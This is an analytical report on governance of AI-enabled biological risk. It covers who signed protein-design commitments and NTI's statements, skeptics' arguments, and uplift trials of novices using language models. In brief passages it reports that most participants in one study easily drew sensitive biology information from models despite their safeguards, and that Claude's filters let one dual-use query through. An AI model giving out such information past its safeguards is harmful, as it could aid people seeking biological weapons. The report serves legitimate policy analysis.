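Protein designers had begun to organise before NTI's forum first met. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023) describes the resulting plan for voluntary guidelines. Ian Haydon of the institute told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference was the organisers' "explicit model".

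They published the result, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), on 8 March 2024. It had more than 100 signatories from over 20 countries at launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and 186 by April 2025. Only active developers of this technology and leaders of research groups could sign, but anyone else could join a separate list of supporters, which had 48 names.

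The signatories made ten voluntary commitments, which the organisers did not plan to enforce. They agreed, for example, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to look for risks in their software and to report worrying research.

The signatories wanted decisions about releasing a model to start from a presumption in favour of openness. They accepted limits on access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", but insisted that nobody should exaggerate the risks or treat them as "an unjustified excuse" for restricting open science.

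The commitments differ from NTI's later framework mainly in who has to justify themselves. Under the commitments, developers of a broad genome model that nobody has tested in the laboratory would release it unless they had identified a meaningful risk that they could not resolve. Carter and Butchello would put the same model at level 2, so users would have to show an affiliation before downloading it. The two approaches would probably treat a model trained on dangerous pathogens the same way.

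The commitments are also compatible with managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, cites them as the basis for biosecurity practices on its platform, where access will depend on the level of risk.

### How far the protein designers overlap with NTI's signatories

The table counts people by the country of their institution, using the first country for the few protein designers listed under two.

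| Base of institution | Protein-design signatories, April 2025 | NTI signatories, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 101 (54%) | 20 (47%) |
| China | 6 (3%) | 4 (9%) |
| Lower-income countries | 2 (1%) | 8 (19%) |
| Other high-income countries | 77 (41%) | 10 (23%) |
| No institution given | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| **Total** | **186** | **43** |

The protein designers come from 23 countries, but the only two signatories from lower-income countries work in Mexico, and none works in India or Africa. The list of supporters is a little broader and includes five people in African countries. A convener who relied on protein designers to represent open science would therefore hear very little from the poorly funded laboratories that openness is supposed to help.

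Only the Harvard geneticist George Church signed both NTI's statement and the protein-design commitments. Seven other NTI signatories are listed as supporters of the commitments: James Diggans, Andrew Hebbeler, Tom Inglesby, Becky Mackelprang, Piers Millett, Claire Qureshi and Jaime Yassif. Sarah Carter, who signed NTI's statement and co-wrote its framework, is on neither protein-design list but helped to draft the commitments. In total, nine of NTI's 43 signatories have a documented link to the commitments, and most of the nine work on biosecurity or fund it.

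Hebbeler and Qureshi also helped draft the commitments. Three of the ten drafters therefore later signed NTI's statement, but only two, Jeffrey Gray and Alexander Rives, are among the 186 signatories of the commitments. Sentinel Bio, which Qureshi runs, also helped pay for both of NTI's reports on safeguards for biological tools. The 186 scientists were prepared to accept the commitments, but protein designers did not write them independently of the biosecurity field.

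Almost no protein designers signed NTI's statement, but this does not show that they rejected it, since most may never have heard that they could sign. The statement also deals mainly with danger and safeguards, so it offers less to someone whose main concern is access to code.

### Whether opponents of release limits took part

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is the clearest case of a public opponent of restrictions who joined one of these efforts. He was an early supporter of the protein-design commitments. The day they launched, he wrote in a post quoted by DailyAI that governments should regulate protein synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself". He said he had promoted the idea at the British summit. He is not among NTI's named members or signatories.

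No prominent opponent of release limits seems to be on either of those NTI lists. The other forums are harder to judge because INHR and the James Martin Center have not named individual participants. Kosmehl described participants at the Spirit of Asilomar who opposed all regulation, but that account was about biotechnology in general.

Supporters of open publication took part. Jenny Molloy, who co-chaired a theme at the Spirit of Asilomar, endorsed the letter about AlphaFold3. Anthony Gitter, one of the letter's ten authors, commented on NTI's managed-access framework, so NTI had advice from at least one person who had campaigned for open code. Carter and Butchello alone were responsible for the framework's recommendations. With Hebbeler, Qureshi and Hanke, Gitter also helped write the recommendations of a January 2025 workshop (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign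 Workshop*).

At least 23 of the people who wrote or endorsed the letter requesting AlphaFold3's code also signed the protein-design commitments, including Gray and the letter's co-author Sergey Ovchinnikov. They wanted journals to enforce their own rules on code, but they also accepted that a developer should hold back a model with a serious unresolved risk.

### People who share tools and people who defend openness

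Many scientists release their models because of their field's customs, a journal's rules or a limited budget, which doesn't make them advocates of openness as a principle. The company EvolutionaryScale and the developers of Evo each made a judgement about a particular product. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and lets academics download a smaller version. Evo's developers released their model openly but left some viral data out of its training.

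Attitudes also vary among academics. Some of the academics Carter and colleagues interviewed saw advantages in keeping a tool closed, such as protecting a future business or having time to finish experiments before publication. Other scientists in the field are suspicious of efforts to restrict protein design tools. An organiser who invites a well-known tool builder cannot assume that person will defend open release.

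Members of Rosetta Commons, a community of scientists who develop protein-modelling software, took a middle position in their advice to the US AI Safety Institute. They said policymakers lacked good evidence on the risks of computational research and should involve scientists in writing any rules. They wanted governments to prioritise synthesis screening, because a design can cause harm only if someone makes it (Rosetta Commons, 2025). LeCun's proposal also puts the checks at the point of manufacture.

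NTI also supports screening, so the disagreement is about whether screening is enough. Relying on screening alone is risky because biological models could help someone disguise a dangerous sequence from a DNA supplier. Limits on release don't address models that are already public, so each measure covers some of the other's weaknesses.

### Why China and lower-income countries may want open models

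At a forum on development in Cairo on 30 September 2026, speakers supported openness as a way to reduce dependence and widen access to AI. Essam Sharaf, a former Egyptian prime minister, warned that AI could make the Global South more dependent on others for software, data and computing power. Gustavo Lema of the Latin American Council of Social Sciences said that China's promotion of open-source models could help more countries use and develop the technology (Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, had an incentive to select favourable remarks, and its report does not mention biological risk. The fear of dependence is still understandable, because a provider can cut off a user in Cairo from a hosted service, but nobody can take back a model that the user has already downloaded. This permanence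 makes open models attractive to such a user, but it also alarms biosecurity specialists.

China's position is different because it supplies open models as well as using them. Its institutions can gain foreign users, partners and goodwill by offering technology that other countries can adapt. They also have reason to distrust a system in which an American platform decides who is a legitimate scientist. They could have either motive without believing that the biological risk is small.

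However, Chinese institutions do not all have the same priorities. The four that endorsed INHR's recommendations, like the Indian and Guinean endorsers, agreed that governments should consider when limits on open models might be appropriate. A biosafety centre's support for this does not necessarily represent the position of a company whose business depends on open release.

Scientists in lower-income countries also have conflicting interests. A laboratory with little computing power might gain more from a free API than from a large model it cannot run. One with good computers but an unreliable internet connection would prefer a model it can download. Geoffrey Otim's proposal for common rules on levels of access would not suit someone who wants every model to be open.

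These differences would matter in a negotiation. Free hosted access might satisfy some African laboratories but not help a Chinese developer that wants to distribute its own model. A promise to give reviewers the code might satisfy many protein designers but not the laboratories or the developer.

In the 2026 policy brief *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith urges the United States and China to agree on norms for open biological models. His two specific recommendations are to monitor online communities for signs of dangerous projects and to set standards for screening laboratory work on harmful agents. Neither would require developers to keep model weights private, so China would probably find them easier to accept than a limit on release.

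## Researchers who doubt the size of the risk

People who doubt that AI adds much to biological risk don't necessarily want every model to be open. Their doubts also differ. Some may think today's chatbots are of little use to an attacker but expect next year's to be dangerous. Others may accept the danger but think governments should spend their money on something other than AI safeguards.

| Doubt about | Typical version | What would weaken it |
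|---|---|---|
| Present models | A chatbot tells an attacker little that a search engine would not | People with AI doing much better than people with only the internet, especially in a laboratory |
| Future models | Biology is too messy, and its data too scarce, for AI to improve quickly | AI designs that work when scientists build them |
| The evidence | Studies lack a fair comparison or stop before the laboratory | Large trials with control groups and physical results |
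| Priorities | DNA checks or defences against natural outbreaks deserve the attention more | Harm that those measures would miss and AI safeguards would prevent |

For *Anonymous answers*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity experts about AI. Four of the twelve whose answers it published were skeptical to some degree. Expert 5 thought that ChatGPT posed no threat and called the warnings "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", but wanted the federal government to start building better DNA-screening tools at once, because AI design tools would soon outpace the existing ones. Expert 9 had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist. Expert 3 doubted that AI could master biology as it had mastered chess, and thought that anything a chatbot said was already on Google.

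None of the four dismissed AI altogether. They were also talking about early systems, since the interviews took place about a year before publication and the questions mention ChatGPT and AlphaFold as recent advances.

### The case for doubt

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest version of the case. Its 13 authors reviewed the research on fears that chatbots help people plan attacks and that biological models help them design new agents. They describe an attack as a chain of steps in which the attacker settles on an idea, obtains biological data, turns the data into a living agent, grows and tests it, and releases it. A chatbot that explains published biology helps mainly near the start, while a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill holds attackers back later. By some estimates the paper cites, only about 30,000 people worldwide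 have the necessary skills and access to materials.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one-in-two chance of producing a sound plan and a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out everything that follows, which makes its overall chance one in 2,000. A chatbot that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this only to one in 1,000, and a study that scored plans would not measure the chance of completing the later steps. Someone who fears a pandemic may still find a doubling alarming. The argument also fails if AI helps with the later steps, so tests in real laboratories are very important.

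Doubters draw their historical evidence from past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which Peppin and colleagues cite, examines how expertise and organisation affected such programmes. Soviet weapons scientists had a state's resources, yet recalled how complicated it was to produce a new strain. Even people who worry about AI accept much of this history. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) that most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising pathogens is so complex.

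Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, accepts that AI could help with design but calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". Laboratories are automating and standardising their work, for good reasons of safety and reproducibility, and she thinks this could gradually lower the barrier by reducing the need for tacit knowledge.

Peppin and colleagues' other main complaint is about unfair comparisons. In a 2023 study, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. The researchers did not test what similar students could have found with a search engine. The other three studies that Peppin and colleagues compared included people with only the internet. Two found no statistically significant gain from AI,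 and in the third Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped with all three, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues pointed out that drug researchers had found AlphaFold's predicted structures less useful than structures measured in experiments. Good biological data are expensive to produce, and companies keep many datasets to themselves. They therefore expected biological models to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI. This prediction was the closest they came to expressing doubt about future systems, and it has held up less well than their other points.

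Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI companies that would have to follow any new rules. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, although anyone can check the studies it cites. Its conclusion was moderate, calling biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat and saying that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

### What the tests have found

In a 2024 study that is now mainly of historical interest, RAND researchers randomly gave 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The participants planned a hypothetical attack in groups, and the plans of those with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger test of GPT-4 with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. Participants with the model did slightly better, but the difference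 could have been due to chance.

Both results supported doubts about the models of the time, but they didn't prove that AI gave no help. Small studies can miss real effects, and neither study involved laboratory work. The results also became outdated quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one participant at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

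#### Virology questions

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people or models must pick every correct statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

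This result is strong evidence against the claim that a chatbot offers nothing beyond a search engine, because the virologists had search engines and still did worse than the chatbot. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about tacit knowledge, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask them or to notice a wrong answer.

#### The laboratory trial of novices

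*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested whether good answers from AI models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

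The participants worked alone on five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. Together the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though they involved a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
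|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The doubters could fairly cite this trial in their favor. Its designers and forecasters had all expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no visible difference. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Participants with AI also had less confidence in it in the eighth week than in the second.

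However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

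The trial also differed from a real plot in ways that could make its results overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, so completing every task did not show that a participant could manage alone. But beginners with more practice at using AI, or with newer models, might have done better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters also considered a stronger result. If a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they thought it would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected the other barriers to prevent much of the effect, as Peppin and colleagues would.

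#### Viruses designed with AI

The case for doubting future biological models weakened more in 2025. Sundaram reports that in March the US National Academies judged that existing tools could not design a new virus, and knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. In September, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California described complete genomes they had designed with the Evo models for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses (King and colleagues, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*).

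AI can now design a working virus, so the remaining doubts about the risk are narrower. The scientists worked from a small and very well-studied kind of virus, most of their designs failed, and it took a skilled team to build and test them. A virus that infects people has to survive immune defences and spread between hosts, and data on those traits are much scarcer. The result is therefore evidence of what a capable laboratory could do, but almost no evidence of what a novice could do with a chatbot.

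#### The results of 2026

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in work done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and let some of them use AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6 per cent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

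The study was small, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few came across published copies of the questions. But a fourfold difference is too large for these problems alone to explain. Researchers who doubt the risk from present models must therefore rely almost entirely on the difference between digital tasks and laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital work than for physical work.

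That gap may be narrowing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, a problem Hong and colleagues had already noticed in one of the tasks. If bad advice held the novices back, a better model could remove that obstacle even if the novices' lab skills stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

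Some laboratory scientists also think the tacit-knowledge argument was always too comforting. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so a government that relies on attackers' inexperience is taking a chance. The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that combining basic skills is harder than learning one of them.

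Both articles come from SecureBio, which advises NTI's working group on evaluation, though RAND staff helped analyze the transcripts. No new trial has yet confirmed that the better advice AI models gave in 2026 leads to better laboratory results, and the doubters can reasonably ask for one.

Developers are still publishing weaker tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. Unlike RAND's study, the trial compared the two models to find out whether the new one would add to the danger that other models already pose. That comparison is relevant to a release decision but does not measure how large the existing danger is.

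Doubts about the evidence have therefore lasted better than doubts about the models, and not only among people who think the risk is small. In late August 2026 Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, published a preprint on how far the available tests fall short of estimating real-world risk (Turner, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, 2026). Doubts about priorities have also lasted, since no test of a model can show where governments should spend their money. In September 2026 quite a few scientists considered existing safeguards sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

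#### Evidence from real users

Until September 2026, the public evidence on this risk came almost entirely from tests. Anthropic then described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Google reported one user who had tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. According to NTI, Anthropic's filters let Claude answer in one of the five cases because the research could also have had a protective purpose.

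These cases make it harder to argue that nobody with relevant skills would turn to a chatbot. They do not show that any of the users wanted a weapon, because the same work can be used to develop a vaccine, and they do not measure how much Claude helped. But they suggest that researchers who study complete beginners may be testing the wrong people, because a trained scientist who needs help in a neighbouring field already has the practical skills that the novices lacked.

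### Whether doubters took part

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has 13 authors, none of whom is among the 43 signatories of NTI's statement or the forum's 19 named members. Sundaram and Ouagrham-Gormley are not on either list, nor are Filippa Lentzos and her three co-authors, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024 that both apathy and hyperbole were clouding the real risks. None of the institutions where the 13 authors worked endorsed INHR's recommendations. Only the two co-chairs signed NTI's joint statement with CACDA.

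People who had already warned about the risk are much easier to find on NTI's list. One signatory, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a US Senate committee in 2022 that identifying a credible pandemic virus would spread agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". Another, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the 2025 article *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

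The missing names are weak evidence about who attended. Some of the forum's members are unnamed, and a doubter can take part in a meeting and still decline to sign. Sella Nevo, one of the six named members of NTI's forum who did not sign, works at RAND, which published the best-known study to find no significant uplift. But a study by Nevo's employer is a poor guide to Nevo's own opinion. Also, many of the critics are AI researchers who may never have heard of NTI's forum.

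NTI's members had access to the evidence that doubters rely on. Ryan Ritterson had worked at Gryphon Scientific, which helped with three of the early studies. Sentinel Bio, which Claire Qureshi runs, helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Members could have discussed the null results in detail with people close to the research, but nothing public shows whether they did.

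The other main forums have published even less about their participants. INHR and the James Martin Center have not named theirs, and neither Tsinghua institute says what the London signatories thought about the size of the risk beyond the text they signed. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) published a list of participants in the Trieste meeting but asked them only to endorse the meeting's report informally. The report contained no recommendations, so someone who doubted the risk could have accepted it without conceding anything.

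#### Disagreement behind closed doors

The clearest account of disagreement at a meeting comes from a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, held with the Future of Life Institute in Washington on 12 June 2025. More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government, including congressional staff, attended. Some argued that chatbots were already increasing the number of people who could attempt something dangerous. Others cautioned that the need for tacit knowledge, variable experiments and poor data still held biology back, and that nobody could say with confidence how quickly AI would change this.

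The organisers reported that many of the most serious risk pathways "remain speculative" and warned policymakers against overconfidence in either direction. One of the papers that participants received beforehand quoted Peppin and colleagues' verdict on the quality of the research. The federation published no attendance list, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cautious participants were prominent skeptics or people who worry about the risk but were careful in what they claimed. The roundtable was also an American event, so it provides limited evidence about the international forums.

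80,000 Hours offered its experts anonymity so that they would speak candidly, and noted that disagreements in the field can become contentious. It chose people it considered trustworthy and established, including government policymakers and foundation grantmakers. Conveners recruit from the same circles, which therefore include skeptics. Any of the four could have attended one of the forums, but their anonymity makes this impossible to check.

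### The effect of asking for signatures

People who sign a joint statement have to accept its premise, so which doubters can sign depends on the wording. NTI's text is mostly about the future. It describes advancing AI capabilities as likely to lower barriers, and dates the worst scenario only to "the next few years". Someone who doubts only the risk from today's models could sign most of it. Peppin and colleagues also placed the risk in the future.

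Other passages are harder for a doubter to accept. The signatories describe the risk as already increasing, agreeing that rapid advances in AI "also increase the risk" of a release and that the combination of benefits and dangers "demands urgent attention". The statement cites no uplift study. A scientist who thinks that the evidence is too poor to support a conclusion, or that natural outbreaks are more urgent, would have to decline to sign.

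Suppose a convener asks 100 experts to sign a statement, and 60 of them think the risk is large while 40 think it is small. If 50 of the 60 sign but only five of the 40 do, 91 per cent of the 55 signatories are worried. An official who reads the list sees near-unanimity in a field that was split 60 to 40. The convener has done nothing dishonest, but the list doesn't show how many people refused to sign.

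#### Why conveners move on to safeguards

In the 2023 NTI report that proposed the forum, Carter and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed about the level of risk and about which tools were most dangerous. One of the forum's stated aims is to develop a shared understanding of the risks, and the working group that NTI runs with Concordia AI aims to improve the tests (NTI). The technical groups can therefore still debate the size of the risk. The signatories of the 2025 statement, however, took the danger as given and argued for acting early because progress is fast and hard to predict.

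The Federation of American Scientists gives the most developed reason for acting before the size of the risk is settled. Many of its participants thought governments could reduce the risk now by combining several defences, such as synthesis screening, disease surveillance and outbreak response plans. Some called these "no-regret" measures because they would be useful in many different emergencies. A meeting can recommend measures that are worth having anyway, even if its participants haven't agreed on how dangerous AI is. INHR, CACDA and the London scientists do not seem to have published a comparable explanation.

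This reasoning is strong for disease surveillance, which would also detect a natural epidemic. It is weaker for limits on models, which burden honest scientists whether or not an attacker ever appears. A government needs some estimate of the danger to judge whether that burden is worthwhile. A forum that recommends limits without discussing the size of the danger leaves out the question that doubters most want to debate.

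The objection is that choosing participants this way selects for agreement. A convener who believes the risk is serious looks for people who can help reduce it, and ends up with a group that finds its seriousness obvious. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since biosecurity specialists often withhold their most detailed scenarios to avoid helping an attacker, and so ask outsiders to accept a conclusion without seeing all the reasons for it. People who decline to take part on those grounds are not necessarily complacent.

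Conveners can reply that a forum will never finish anything if its participants debate its premise at every meeting, and that climate negotiators do not invite people to debate whether the planet is warming. The climate comparison is only partly fair, because climate scientists have a long record of measurements, while the best laboratory evidence on AI uplift is one trial of models that were already out of date when its results appeared.

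A convener could deal with much of the objection with little effort by asking each participant for an anonymous estimate of the risk before circulating a draft, then publishing the range beside the statement. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that this need not deepen the divisions. After its forecasters learned the results of the 2025 trial and saw each other's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. A government would learn more from agreement of that kind than from a list of names, because it would include the people who started out unconvinced.

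### When perception matters more than capability

In September 2026 Nathan Paxton of NTI argued that there is reason for concern regardless of how much AI really helps with biological weapons. He wrote that these weapons are not obviously useful to a state, since they are slower and less predictable than other weapons, but that a government might want them anyway if it believed a rival was gaining an advantage. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals and generally assume the worst of each other.

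Paxton applied this to the United States and China. American politicians and executives talk about keeping the most powerful AI from China, and some of the same debate is about technology that might end humanity. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this combination as a threat, despite any reassurances. They might then reassess American intentions on biological weapons too, and take defensive steps that alarm Washington.

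A skeptic could accept all of this, because a weapons programme is dangerous even if a government starts it after overestimating AI. But the argument is limited because it concerns states, whereas most uplift studies are about individuals with little training, and because Paxton offered a theory of how China might react without evidence that it had reacted that way.

If exaggerated beliefs about AI can push a state towards biological weapons, a forum statement that overstates what AI can do may add to the danger, particularly when well-known scientists from several countries have signed it. Understating the risk could be just as harmful if it delayed safeguards. Asking a few informed doubters to comment on a draft would help conveners avoid overstatement, and the doubters would not have to sign the final version.

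## How far the participants shaped the recommendations

A list of signatories is poor evidence of who influenced a text, because a skeptic can change a draft without signing it and others can sign without having changed anything. The wording is better evidence, since it may reflect the priorities of the groups that influenced it.

Four texts overlap enough to compare. NTI published its forum's statement in July 2025, with three recommended actions in a separate announcement. INHR issued 20 recommendations in December 2025, and NTI and CACDA issued seven calls in February 2026. The London scientists signed their statement in April 2026, and Tsinghua AIR reproduces it in full. The table omits what the scientists wrote about cyberattacks.

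| | NTI statement and actions | INHR recommendations | NTI–CACDA calls | London statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | "Malicious actors" of any kind; also accidents | Malicious actors, including terrorists; also accidents | Non-state actors | Non-state actors, from terrorist groups to individuals |
| Certainty about the risk | Already rising; worst case possible within a few years | Profound risks possible; no date | New risks exist; no size or date | AI already helps with some tasks; mass-casualty attacks may be possible soon |
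| Open models | Nothing | Consider when limits might be appropriate | Nothing | Filter dangerous biology out of training data; keep the most dangerous capabilities for validated users |
| Synthesis screening | In the statement, a defence that AI could evade; nothing in the actions | Establish policies, which could include legal requirements | Mandatory, in line with each country's laws and practices | Comprehensive and mandatory |
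| Sharing of benefits and capacity | Global benefits described; no request to share them | Train a workforce; share information on threats | Exchanges, workshops and joint training | Stronger defences, especially for regions with weak biosecurity |
| Role of the BWC | Nothing | Strengthen it; consider a source of scientific advice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Binding or voluntary | Statement unspecific; actions include guidelines, regulations and financial incentives | Regular safety tests required; mandates on companies only to be considered | Mandatory screening; other calls unspecific | Mandatory screening; official oversight of models in tiers |

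All four combine a warning with hopes for what AI could do for society, and none records a specific disagreement among the participants.

### A warning and a separate list of actions

Most of NTI's statement describes a danger. The signatories make their only request at the end, calling on governments, industry, universities, philanthropies and civil society to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". They do not name a law, a test or a limit on any model.

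In *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, NTI recommends that governments and private funders pay for research on safeguards for biological AI tools. It also wants life science funders to weigh biosecurity when they award grants, and governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Yoshua Bengio and Oyewale Tomori did not ask for new regulations by signing, though a hurried reader could conclude that they did, because the headline attributes the call for action to international experts.

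NTI has not explained why it separated the two. The signatories may have disagreed about remedies, some employers may not let staff endorse policies, or NTI may have expected a short warning to attract more names. Disagreement can't fully explain what is missing, because NTI's own three actions also leave out open models and synthesis screening, and NTI needed nobody's permission to include them.

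### Which attackers the texts cover

NTI's signatories wrote about "malicious actors", a phrase that could include a government. They also feared that weaker defences would make biological weapons seem more useful, a concern that applies to armies as much as to terrorists. INHR's endorsers wanted countries to reaffirm the norm against creating biological weapons. The NTI–CACDA and London texts deal only with non-state actors.

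That focus suits a text written by Americans and Chinese, because neither side has to accuse the other and both governments can treat the threat as shared. But it leaves out state weapons programmes and the cycle of suspicion between Washington and Beijing that NTI's Nathan Paxton described.

Chinese participation alone does not explain the narrower focus. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from its 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposed a ban on helping "actors" design weapons of mass destruction, with no exception for states, even though just over half the signatories came from China.

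The difference between the English and Chinese footnotes in the London statement also affects who counts as a threat. A private laboratory that secretly worked for a government could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, which covers only actors without government authorisation.

### Screening: firm requests with a national condition

The firmest wording in three of the four texts is about synthesis screening, probably because people who disagree about AI models can still agree on it. The Decoder reported that even the protein designers who wanted openness to be the default had pledged in 2024 to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen.

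The two texts that recommend mandatory screening both refer to national law. The London scientists wanted countries to build on "existing national regulatory frameworks". NTI and CACDA wanted requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". They may have meant only that each country has to write its own law. But practices can be voluntary, so a government could do very little and argue that its suppliers' customary screening already fits the wording.

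INHR was less insistent that screening policies have legal force but more specific about who they should cover. It wanted them to apply to DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of desktop synthesis machines. Those machines matter because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order.

### Open models: three different approaches

INHR's tenth recommendation is cautiously worded. The endorsers begin by recommending that governments "consider the following measures", and the tenth is itself to consider under what circumstances regulating open models might be appropriate. Its one concrete example is limiting access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

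Only five of the 20 recommendations use the verb "consider". Three of those deal with open models, mandates on companies and a new source of scientific advice for the BWC, subjects on which governments or companies are likely to disagree. In other recommendations, INHR wants governments to "establish" screening policies and to "create or designate" a national point of contact.

The London scientists made more definite recommendations. They wanted developers of open-weight models to study and introduce data filtering, which means removing dangerous biological information from training data. They called it one of the few measures available for such models, but acknowledged that it would not be a lasting solution on its own. They also wanted access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets limited to validated users until broader defences mature.

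These requests are hard to combine. Nobody can restrict a downloaded model to validated users, so a developer whose filtering failed would have to keep the weights private. The London scientists did not say this explicitly about biology, but they came much closer on cyberattacks, where they proposed a legal compact on capability thresholds that would delay a model's release. They thought delays particularly important for open weights. Perhaps they could agree on delays only for the more urgent threat, or perhaps they expected filtering to be enough for biology.

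The joint text from NTI and CACDA doesn't mention open models, although NTI promoted managed access to the riskier biological models on its own in 2026. No other pair of texts is as close to a controlled comparison, because both have the same convener and year, and the main difference is that the joint text also needed a Chinese signature.

The joint statement is only loosely related to AI and biological risk, because it covers biotechnology in general and only two of its seven calls mention AI. Silence on this subject is also common. Goldsmith argues that the biological risk from open models remains largely neglected amid the race between the United States and China.

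### How consensus drafting changes a text

Suppose 12 people are drafting a statement and one of them proposes that governments stop developers from releasing biological models that could help someone design a pathogen. Eight agree. A tool developer objects to any ban, a lawyer doubts that her government has the power, and two scientists want better evidence first. The chair wants all 12 signatures and has several ways to get them:

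- drop the sentence
- soften it, so that governments "should consider whether" to act
- make it conditional on national law
- narrow it to models trained on the most sensitive data
- move it to another document that only its supporters sign.

Any of these could keep everyone's support, but an outside reader would no longer know that eight of the 12 had favoured a ban, because a group in which only one person did could have written the same sentence.

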